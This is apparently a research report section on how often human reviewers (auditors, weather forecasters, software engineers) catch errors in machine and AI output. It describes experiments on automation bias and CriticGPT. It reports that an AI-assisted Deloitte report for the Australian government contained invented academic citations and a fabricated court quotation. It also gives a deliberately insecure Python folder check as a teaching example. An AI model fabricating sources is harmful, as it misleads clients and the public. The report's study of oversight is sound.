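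### What accountants and finance managers catch

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured how often auditors catch a language model's errors. The closest is an experiment on managers in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The paper came out in July 2026, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, but the figures here are from a preliminary draft dated March.

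Finance managers in the study reviewed budget documents, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. All the documents contained planted errors. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible. Some managers believed they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

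Among the 713 managers who submitted their reviews, those with drafts from the AI tool caught an average of 41% of the errors. About 70% of the passages they flagged were wrong. On average, neither figure differed significantly between the three labels. The results combine finance and HR managers, none of whom took part as an auditor, and the researchers had planted the errors, so 41% is only a rough guide to how many errors auditors would catch.

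The share of flags that were correct, 70%, matters as much as the catch rate, because a review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's flags are correct. These managers were well above half, but their documents were full of errors. If errors were ten times rarer and the managers behaved the same way, only about 19% of their flags would be correct. A finance manager who looked up each flagged figure would then waste time, and one who changed the figures without looking them up would do more harm than good.

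The managers also had little idea how well they had done. After the task, they could ask for a further review, which brought a reward if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and a penalty if they had caught more. Managers reviewing the AI tool's drafts made the choice that matched their performance only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the draft, managers reviewed a document less carefully when its author was described as an AI employee instead of an AI tool, but only if their organizations already listed AI agents on their charts of staff or workflow. In that group, the description lowered the catch rate by about 7 percentage points, from 37%. These managers also held themselves less responsible for the documents and asked for further review more often. HRD applies the finding to managers in general, but only about a quarter of those surveyed worked in such organizations,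 so the result needs repeating.

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms that used AI-based accounting software, which attached a confidence score to its suggestions. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that junior staff more often accepted the output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain.

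This skill is useful but doesn't help with confident errors, which come with a high score. The figures on stepping in also don't show how often the accountants were right to do so. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) describes a small pilot experiment by the same researchers, in which people with AI help categorized accounts faster and more accurately than people without it. Their overall accuracy doesn't show how often they caught the AI's errors either.

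Repeated use might also affect how hard auditors think. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether handing work to generative AI reduces auditors' motivation, and whether their judgment then suffers on the next task. Their judgment could decline even if the AI made no errors.

### What audit firms measure

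Audit firms could fill some of these gaps from their own records, but the largest British firms were not doing so when the FRC asked them in 2024. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approve automated tools for use in audits. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. After release, they mainly counted how many teams used the tool, typically to manage licenses, and one firm reported usage against targets.

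None of the six firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Testing a tool in advance gives some indication of its error rate, but doesn't show whether auditors notice the remaining errors. Usage figures could mislead, because a team that accepts every output and a team that checks every output both count as users. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form. Others said they covered them in training and guidance.

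The review describes an early stage of adoption, when some firms were using machine learning to look for unusual transactions but had limited generative AI to chatbots and similar assistants. They were also planning extra approval steps for AI, and some may have improved their monitoring since then. The FRC published the web version with a warning that an AI tool had converted it from a PDF and that no human had verified the result.

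In 2026 the FRC issued guidance on generative AI and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, the guidance sets out ways for firms to gain appropriate confidence in an AI's output, with examples such as summarizing board minutes and reviewing contracts. Choosing safeguards remains a matter of professional judgment, and firms and the individuals responsible for audits remain accountable for the results. This accountability gives auditors a reason to check AI output, but the outcome effect discourages their staff from doing so. If a firm counted the AI errors its staff caught, it could at least show supervisors what the checking had achieved.

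### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-known AI failure at an accounting firm came from consulting work. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalizes people who break the conditions of their unemployment benefits. Deloitte was not giving an opinion on a set of accounts, so the case isn't evidence about how well auditors examine financial statements. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* notes that the work was called an "independent assurance review", which makes it sound like an audit.

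The department published the report on 4 July 2025. It cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted the media. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues.

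Deloitte's client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, learned of the problem from a journalist. In an email that the department later released, a deputy secretary forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day. On 27 August the department passed on further questions, this time about the report's citations of court cases. The department published a corrected version online in October, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars (US$290,000). Deloitte said that the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

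Even if that is right, the false references had passed through both Deloitte and the department. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, argues that someone almost certainly reviews such documents before publication, and that traditional reviews are failing to catch AI's mistakes. Published failures can't show how often reviews succeed, just as court decisions can't show how often lawyers catch invented cases. But traditional reviews may miss AI's mistakes because a reviewer who trusts a colleague to have read the sources will mostly check the argument and the writing, and a language model can make both look sound.

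The invented works stood out to Rudge because he knew what his colleagues had written, much as "basilar ganglia" stood out to a neurologist. He had no duty to be skeptical and no special access to Deloitte's files. Any of the earlier readers could have discovered that the works didn't exist by searching for the titles. If the AI had attributed them to scholars Rudge didn't know, he might have had no more reason to search than the earlier readers did.

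## Weather forecasters correcting computer forecasts

Unlike audit firms, weather services have decades of data on whether experts' corrections helped, because they store the computer's forecast, the forecaster's corrected version and the weather that followed. Forecasters also meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition better than most professionals do, since the atmosphere follows stable physical laws and forecasters learn the outcome within days. If frequent feedback teaches people to catch machine errors, forecasters should therefore have learned to catch them.

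### From guidance to score

Forecasters call the computer's output "guidance." Most of it comes from numerical weather prediction, in which a computer estimates the current state of the atmosphere and uses physical equations to calculate how it will change. An ensemble combines many such forecasts to show how much the outcome could vary. Statistical programs then correct errors that a model makes repeatedly, such as predicting afternoon temperatures that are too low in a particular valley. The US National Weather Service calls its long-running version Model Output Statistics (MOS).

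*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how a national forecasting office in Maryland worked in 2012. On the overnight shift, the main American model's forecast arrived at 05:00 Universal Time and the European model's at 07:00. The forecaster compared them with each other and with observations, drew lines of equal rainfall on a map by hand, and issued the result by 10:00. After the forecast period, an analyst used gauges and radar to map the actual rainfall, and software scored the human and computer forecasts against that map. *Verification of the National Blend of Models* reports that a National Weather Service laboratory also routinely compares official forecasts with computer guidance.

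Forecasters have less independent evidence the further ahead they forecast. For the first 6 to 12 hours, the Maryland forecasters relied mainly on observations. Beyond 36 hours, they almost always blended the forecasts of several models. At that range, a forecaster can check a model only against other models, which may share its error.

### What calibration tables show

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains about 30% of the time when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) covers 771 sets of forecasts made by 14 forecasters in St. Louis over one winter. On average, the forecasters gave any one place about a 23% chance of rain, and it rained 23% of the time. They were slightly too cautious, because it rained a little less often than forecast when they gave low probabilities and a little more often when they gave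 high ones.

The same people did much worse when asked for the chance of rain somewhere in the metropolitan area. Their average answer was 24%, but at least one of the area's 20 gauges recorded rain 33% of the time. In 59 sets, they gave the whole area a lower chance of rain than one of the places inside it, which is impossible. The official program checked its forecasts at a single gauge, so the forecasters had probably never received feedback on forecasts for the whole area.

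Their judgment of temperature was also uneven. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports an experiment in Denver in which two forecasters centered a 5°F range on their best guess and gave the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. The table shows the probabilities they used more than three times, with counts calculated from the published shares.

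| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Hits expected if well calibrated | Actual hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| 50% | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| 60% | 31 | 19 | 11 |
| 70% | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The 60% row is the most informative because it has the most forecasts. Well-calibrated forecasters would have been right about 19 times, but these forecasters were right only 11 times, a bigger shortfall than bad luck would readily explain. In the 80% row they were right all eight times, which is only weak evidence of underconfidence because a well-calibrated forecaster would do the same about one time in six. Over all 122 forecasts, they were overconfident, giving an average probability of 60% but being right 46% of the time.

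Two other forecasters did the reverse, choosing a range wide enough to have a 50% or 75% chance of containing the temperature. Their ranges contained it 45% and 73% of the time, close to the intended rates. The difference between the two pairs' results could come from the method or the people, since only two forecasters used each method. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. The St. Louis and Denver results suggest that their reliability depends on being asked a familiar question in a suitable way.

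### A fifth of the way to the machine

Forecasters who know how uncertain the weather is may not know when to distrust a computer. Murphy and Winkler also had 15 forecasters in Seattle and in Great Falls, Montana, estimate the chance of rain twice, first after studying everything except the new statistical guidance and again after seeing it.

The guidance was slightly more accurate than the forecasters in Great Falls and less accurate in Seattle. Yet when the two disagreed, forecasters moved toward the guidance by similar amounts, 18% of the way in Great Falls and 20% in Seattle. As a result, their scores rose very slightly in Great Falls and fell very slightly in Seattle.

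The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also moved about 18% of the way toward the AI. For the forecasters, such a small change may have been reasonable, because they had already studied much of the information behind the guidance. They also had little time to learn how accurate it was in their own city, since this kind of guidance became routine only in 1972, the year the experiment began. The result shows how experienced forecasters treated unfamiliar guidance, but it is little evidence of what they could learn from years of feedback on it.

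### Where forecasters beat the computer

Novak and colleagues examined what forecasters added after decades of such feedback. They measured rain forecasts by the threat score, which is the area where heavy rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the area where it was forecast, observed or both. If a forecast puts heavy rain in 100 map squares and heavy rain falls in 100, with 40 squares in common, the score is 40/160, or 0.25. The main American model scored 0.25 in 2012 for at least an inch of rain on the first day of the forecast, up from 0.14 in 1993. At its long-term rate of improvement, the model would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters.

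| Forecast | Where forecasters did better | Where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 inch of rain, day 1 | 20–40% better than two American models, 5–15% better than the European model | No significant difference from the corrected ensemble in 2012 |
| At least 1 inch of rain, day 3 | Better than the main American model, and slightly better than the European one | No significant difference from the corrected ensemble in 2012 |
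| At least 3 inches of rain, day 1 | Significantly better than the European model in 2011 and 2012 | About the same as the corrected ensemble |
| At least 3 inches of rain, day 3 | No significant advantage in 2011 or 2012 | Worse than the American model in 2001 and 2003, and than the European model in 2009 |
| Maximum temperature, days 3–7 | 4–9% better than MOS | Worse than the corrected European ensemble on days 5–7 |

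The corrected ensemble for rain combined several models and adjusted for their usual errors. It was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline, and the forecasters did not clearly improve on its accuracy. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, the office would have done better to issue the corrected European ensemble unchanged. These comparisons cover only two years for rain and one for temperature. They also measure only accuracy, while forecasters also explain the forecast to the people who have to act on it.

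The best evidence that forecasters recognize machine errors comes from their large corrections. They rarely changed a MOS temperature by more than 8°F, but when they did, they usually moved it in the right direction and improved on it by about 15% on average. Their frequent small changes improved it by about 5%. These figures don't show what share of large MOS errors the forecasters caught, because they leave out the ones that went uncorrected. The forecasters could also see other models, including the European one, so some of their corrections may have come from relying on a better model.

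Mass and Baars compared official forecasts with statistical guidance, including a simple average of three models' guidance, in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*. The study covered 29 American locations for a year from August 2003, and the average matched or beat the official forecasts at nearly every location. The forecasters did best against the guidance for the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal.

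Feedback most easily teaches forecasters the errors that a model makes repeatedly, but a statistical program can learn those too and correct them every time. The errors left for people to catch are mostly unusual ones, which they have the least practice with. Novak and colleagues note that the programs also do poorly in unusual weather, because they have few past cases to learn from. A forecaster who understands why a storm is unusual may still improve on the guidance, and the large temperature corrections suggest that some do.

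### Snellman's warning

In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman, chief scientist for the National Weather Service's western region, warned that forecasters were starting to pass on the computer's forecasts without checking them. He called the problem "meteorological cancer" because it grew slowly. A forecaster could get through a shift by putting the guidance into words, without using any knowledge of meteorology. Snellman partly blamed incentives, since supervisors usually criticized forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. Auditors face much the same incentives when they investigate a suspicion.

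He admitted that some of his evidence was weak. The accuracy of Chicago's forecasts had declined for six years and then recovered, which could have had many causes. There was a better test in his own region, where headquarters began in December 1975 to score each office's rain forecasts against MOS and send every office a weekly ranking. Forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking, but it grew that winter and was the largest ever for the later forecast periods.

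One winter without a comparison group can't prove that the ranking caused the improvement. If it did, the forecasters had lost interest more than ability, since a lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild. San Francisco, the leading office, also had continuous loops of satellite images, which Snellman partly credited. Motivation may have worked best where forecasters had good independent evidence.

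How a service scores its forecasters also matters. In forecasts for airports, Snellman's forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS. The official scoring method rated the two about equal, even though pilots need to know about low cloud. Snellman concluded that the human forecasts were better, but these two percentages alone don't establish that, because forecasters can catch more low cloud by predicting it more often, which also produces more false warnings.

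Evidence since then is mixed. The Maryland forecasters' lead over temperature guidance shrank over 30 years, as Snellman would have predicted, but better guidance would have narrowed the lead even if the forecasters had stayed just as diligent. Their lead over the European model's rain forecasts nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012, which is hard to explain if they merely passed the guidance on. Novak and colleagues credit a policy of starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confidence is high, which is sensible when the guidance is usually right.

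Snellman also asked whether forecasters who normally accept the guidance could perform well in a critical situation, and compared them to athletes who never practice. None of these studies tested how well forecasters could work without guidance, so they don't answer his question.

### Forecasters and AI weather models

AI weather models learn from records of past weather how the atmosphere tends to develop, instead of solving physical equations step by step. Germany's weather service now uses one called AICON alongside ICON, its physics-based model. Before adopting AICON, the service had its forecasters compare it with other models almost every day. According to *AICON* (2026), they found it useful and about as good as ICON, including for rain, but noticed that it tended to underpredict extremes and produce smoother maps. The service did not measure how often they recognized these tendencies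 in individual forecasts.

Forecasters' familiarity with physics-based models may only partly help them with AI. Stephen Jascourt, of the National Weather Service's training division, listed signs that help forecasters improve on a physics-based model. One is a mismatch between the model's starting conditions and what satellites, radar or aircraft observe. This check should still work with AI models that start from a similar estimate of current weather. Another is a failure typical of the model, such as a "bomb" of implausibly heavy rain. An AI model that smooths out extremes may instead predict a storm that is too weak, which forecasters could easily mistake for ordinary weather.

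Forecasters can't assume, however, that AI models will fail in extreme weather. A study cited in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based models did better than AI models on record-breaking extremes. But *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a record-breaking snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025. The European forecasting center's AI model predicted it ten days ahead, earlier than the center's physics-based model did, although its training data contained nothing similar. A forecaster who rejected the prediction as implausible would have been wrong. The model's developers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such predictions are right.

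The same paper notes that forecasters value physically plausible output and recognizable weather patterns. Both are reasonable to look for, but a wrong forecast can have them too. Other researchers, including Cains and colleagues and Wirz and colleagues, both cited in *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), have studied how much American forecasters trust AI guidance, but trust is different from accuracy in deciding when to overrule it. None of the evaluations described here measured how often forecasters caught an AI model's errors or made its correct forecasts worse, so the measured gains from human correction all come from older kinds of guidance.

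## Software engineers reviewing AI-written code

Software engineers can run a program and see it fail within seconds, while weather forecasters wait hours or days to learn whether the computer was wrong. Engineers also review a great deal of AI-written code. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In May, Claude wrote a little over 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from single digits in early 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026).

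According to the filing, the amount of code contributed per engineer per day was also more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic didn't define a contribution or disclose how much of Claude's code went into use without human changes. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that an amended filing in November repeated the figures and warned investors that the models might improve faster than Anthropic can evaluate them.

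### Which errors the fast feedback exposes

Programmers write automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many companies run them on every proposed change. For the errors that tests cover, programming is about as kind a learning environment as any profession has. Other errors take much longer to appear.

| Error | What exposes it | How soon |
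|---|---|---|
| The program crashes or a component is missing | Running it | Seconds |
| The result is wrong for an input that someone tested | A failed test | Seconds or minutes |
| The result is wrong for an input that nobody tested | A user who happens to enter it | Days to years |
| The code has a security flaw | An attacker or a security review | Possibly never |
| The program does the wrong job well | The people who needed a different job done | After release |
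| A test checks for the wrong result | Someone who works out the right result separately | Possibly never |

When an AI writes both the code and the tests, any misinterpretation of the request will probably appear in both, so the code will pass the tests.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes 163 lines of AI-written code that controlled permissions in a programming tool. The code had passed its automated checks and a developer had approved it. A structured review then found two serious design flaws, including a list of permitted programs that left out five common ones. Tests don't catch this kind of omission if nobody thought of the missing programs. A single case can't show how common such flaws are.

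### A folder check that passes its tests

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people this task and found that the AI often just checked how the file's path begins. A function of that kind might look like this:

```python
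import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full)
```

The code is short and readable, and it gives the right result on the first three paths below, the ones a programmer is most likely to test.

| Path | What should happen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Opens | Opens |
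| /etc/passwd | Refused | Refused |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Refused | Refused, because the second line of the function simplifies the path to /etc/passwd |
| /safedir-old/salaries.txt | Refused | Opens |
| /safedir/shortcut, a link to /etc/passwd | Refused | Opens |

The fourth path gets through because "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir". The fifth gets through because the function checks the link's location, not its target. Ordinary users would never notice either problem, since every file they are supposed to open does open. The feedback is still instant, but to get it a reviewer has to suspect the problem and try a path that the function should refuse.

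### More confidence in less secure code

Perry's study had 47 participants, about two-thirds of them undergraduates. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without it. On the folder task, 12% of the AI users wrote a secure answer, compared with 29% of the others. On a task to add an entry to a database, 36% of the AI users and 7% of the others left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands where the program expects ordinary text.

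One participant asked the AI for code to sign a message digitally. The code failed to run, and the error messages quickly helped the participant find and fix a trivial error, a missing component. The participant then wrote tests, which passed without exposing a serious security flaw, and submitted the insecure answer.

On every task, the AI users rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other participants rated theirs. AI users whose answers were insecure trusted the AI more than those whose answers were secure. Passing tests may have contributed to the AI users' confidence, although the study didn't examine that.

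The evidence that AI made the code less secure is weaker than the study's title might suggest. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment in which people who wrote C code with AI help produced only 10% more security bugs than people without it. Codex is also long obsolete, so we can infer little about today's assistants from these rates.

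Training in security seems to have helped a little. In the combined analysis, participants who had never taken a security class wrote less secure code (p = 0.049). Participants with more years of programming tended to write more secure code, but this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

### How many planted flaws reviewers catch

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) provides clearer catch rates, though for code that reviewers had no reason to think an AI had written. The researchers asked 146 developers, most of whom reviewed code every day, to review a proposed change. Each change contained an ordinary bug in handling an unusual case, plus one of two security flaws. The flaw was SQL injection for 80 developers and, for the other 66, a failure to check that a user-supplied quantity was acceptable. Both flaws come from trusting the user's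 input, but only SQL injection is famous.

When reviewers missed the security flaw in the first review, the researchers warned them that the code contained one and invited them to look again.

| Planted error | Found at first | Found after the warning | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 developers) | 52 (65%) | 13 | 65 (81%) |
| Unchecked quantity (66 developers) | 14 (21%) | 7 | 21 (32%) |
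| Ordinary bug (146 developers) | 76 (52%) | 0 | 76 (52%) |

The warning helps separate deciding to check from checking successfully. Of the 28 developers who missed the SQL injection, 13 found it once they knew to look for a security flaw. Some said they had been looking for good programming practice and needed a reminder to think about security. Of the 52 who missed the unchecked quantity, only seven found it after the warning, so most apparently couldn't recognize the flaw even when looking for one. A second look alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because nobody found the ordinary bug that way.

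Developers also found SQL injection more often than the ordinary bug, even though security flaws are hard to discover by running a program. SQL injection is a textbook pattern, and developers who found it often said that it was common and easy to notice. The errors reviewers catch by reading seem to depend more on which patterns they have learned than on which errors running the program would reveal.

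Reviewing code often and thinking about security flaws when writing code both significantly predicted who found the security flaw, but years of experience did not. The statistical model included more than 20 characteristics for only 146 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. The habits may not be the cause, since a developer who reviews code often may work for a company that takes security seriously. Still, the result is consistent with the theory that practice at the specific task matters more than years in the profession.

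### Longer looks at code labeled as AI-written

Newer studies with catch rates for human reviewers are hard to find, but *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked where engineers looked. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organizations reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labeled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the instruction that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw each of these sections without the label, so any difference came from the label.

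Engineers looked longer at code with the AI label, especially when the code was complicated. They spent about 5 more seconds on a six-line section that normally took 15, and about 15 more seconds (60%) on a 25-line section. The label made no meaningful difference on very short sections. It also made no claim about the code's accuracy, whereas the Wikipedia experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found that people checked less when an AI displayed high confidence.

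The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest close reading. The jumps were equally long with and without the label. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI's code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only spent more time on it.

That conclusion depends on treating the length of the jumps as a measure of thoroughness. An engineer who read the same lines twice would take longer without making shorter jumps, and might well notice something the second time. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The files in this experiment contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many the participants found, and had told them their performance wouldn't be assessed. So it remains unknown whether the extra time helped.

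The interviews suggest another reason why extra attention may not be enough. Twelve of the 32 engineers changed what they looked for when they saw the label, and how they changed it depended on how much they trusted AI. A test manager who expected AI code to be logically sound but untidy paid little attention to the labeled sections unless there was time to spare. A developer who expected AI code to pass tests "but still be logically wrong" searched it for faulty reasoning. Either approach works when the expectation is right, but models change quickly, so an engineer who looks for last year's typical errors may miss new ones.

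Seven engineers treated the instruction given to the AI as a requirement and compared the code with it. This helps check whether the AI did what it was asked to do, but it can't reveal that the request itself was wrong. In an earlier study, reviewers who believed a machine had written the code looked less at the code and more at its tests. This habit is riskier because the tests aren't independent evidence if the same machine wrote them.

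The amount of code limits how far engineers can apply any of these habits. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 45 times as many. Khojah's participants had ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines, and at that pace reviewing 4,500 lines would take almost ten hours a day. The engineer would have to leave some of the review to other people or machines.

### OpenAI's critic and its false alarms

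In the best-known experiment with machine reviewers, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then compared CriticGPT's reviews with those of other contractors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

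CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The choice of bugs, if anything, favored the humans, because the contractors who planted them were supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and third because the bugs were difficult. If they are right, much of the critic's advantage came from commenting on more things.

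Commenting on more things also produces more false alarms. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. The researchers could adjust how many problems it raised, but reviews that caught more real bugs tended to contain more false ones.

The researchers then gave contractors the critic's comments as a first draft. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working without the critic. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. They seem to have mainly filtered its comments, which would explain why they removed false alarms without finding many more bugs. People who reviewed the code without seeing the critic's comments might have found different bugs, and combining the two lists afterward might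 have caught more than either did, but the experiment didn't try this.

The critic also found problems that people had missed. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, OpenAI asked a person to review the answer again with the critic's comments. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without the critic, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged, but flagging suspicious answers is useful when there are too many to check.

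When serious flaws are rare, most of a critic's alarms may be false, and engineers may start dismissing them unread, as radiologists learn to discount marks on mammograms. But unlike radiologists, engineers can often check an alarm by running the code. In the folder example, an engineer can confirm the critic's warning about similarly named folders in a minute by creating /safedir-old, putting a file in it and trying to open it. If a critic supplied such a test with every warning, engineers could reject its false alarms quickly. This won't work for a vague complaint about the design, or for a flaw that appears only when thousands of people use the program at once.

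Running the code is also a good way to check the proposed repair. OpenAI's paper reproduces a comment in which CriticGPT correctly warned about both similarly named folders and links. Among other options, the comment suggested a function called commonpath, which compares whole folder names and so would refuse /safedir-old. But commonpath doesn't follow links. An engineer who relied on it without adding a step to find out where each link leads would fix the folder-name problem, but the fifth path in the table would still open.

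### Whether AI reviewers can replace human skill

The OpenAI experiment is evidence for replacing human reviewers, since people working with the AI critic caught no more bugs than the critic alone. Its human reviewers were contractors working on short pieces of unfamiliar code, and McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely have beaten the models of the time. But models have improved greatly since 2024, and they also do checks that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which the AI found a possibly fatal error.

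AI reviewers can do much worse when the code doesn't contain the information they need. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments on short functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialized knowledge the function required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, the AI raised a separate issue about whether the data were sorted and declared the function correct. The right method may depend on a contract or industry convention that a reviewer can't know from the code alone. A person who works in the business might spot the error at once. The study used only five functions per experiment and didn't compare the AI with people, so it can't show how often people would catch errors the AI misses.

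Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In that study's third experiment, four AI tools reviewed the functions, but two of them ran versions of Claude. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that one review session found 57% of the defects in five pieces of work, while three AI personas in separate sessions together found 84%. This suggests that repeated reviews can catch more defects, but five pieces of work from one project are a small sample. More reviewers will also usually raise more false alarms. And if every reviewer lacks the same fact about what the program should do, their agreement is no evidence that the program is right.

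People who supervise AI reviewers can lose their independence too. In the study of research papers, one scientist admitted that they hadn't gone through the code to verify an AI's claim. Another used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to check several claims, one of which apparently came from a Claude model. These comments don't show how often this happens, but an engineer with 4,500 lines to review would face the same temptation.

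On this evidence, AI can take over much of the line-by-line search for familiar bugs, while people remain most useful where they know something that isn't in the code. Before seeing the AI's version, an engineer can write down what the program must do and include examples worked out by hand. For the folder function, the engineer would list the paths it must refuse, including similarly named folders and links. Automated tests can then check those examples every time the code changes, revealing hidden errors within seconds. But the engineer has to know that links are a danger. Most of the developers who missed the unchecked quantity couldn't find it even after a warning.

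## Training people on a machine that fails

The developers who couldn't find the unchecked quantity even after a warning were told only that the code contained a security flaw, and the experiment gave them no training. Other researchers have varied the training to test whether people catch more machine errors after learning about such errors or experiencing some.

### Telling people about the errors

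Linda Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the experiment in which students flew a basic simulator with or without a computer aid. The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students who used it often missed the unflagged events and followed the wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it had correctly announced 81% of events, when the actual figure was 94%. They already believed the aid was fallible, so another warning about this would have given them no new information.

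Students made more errors of both kinds if they thought the aid made their responses more accurate or relieved them of responsibility for monitoring. They had some reason to think it improved their accuracy, as the shares of correct responses calculated from Skitka's averages show.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
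| 12 events on which it was wrong or silent | 47% | 99% |
| All 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Overall, students did better with the aid. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong or silent on about 20% of events. To be useful, training would have to raise the 47% without lowering the 94% much.

If people make errors because they feel that the aid has taken over their responsibility, holding them accountable might help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on 181 participants in an experiment published in 2000. Participants who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors than those who didn't. In the 1998 cockpit experiment, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for the lives of everyone on board, so having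 to answer to a researcher may have added little. If so, accountability should help most in jobs where nobody currently asks reviewers how many errors they let through.

Skitka also compared three kinds of training, using 144 students who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. All of them learned that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The first group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges. The second learned that they must check every instruction. The third learned the same rule, and also that people tend to rely too much on such aids. They were also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. Half of each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

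Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member made no difference. People apparently followed the rule more often when they understood the mistake it was meant to prevent.

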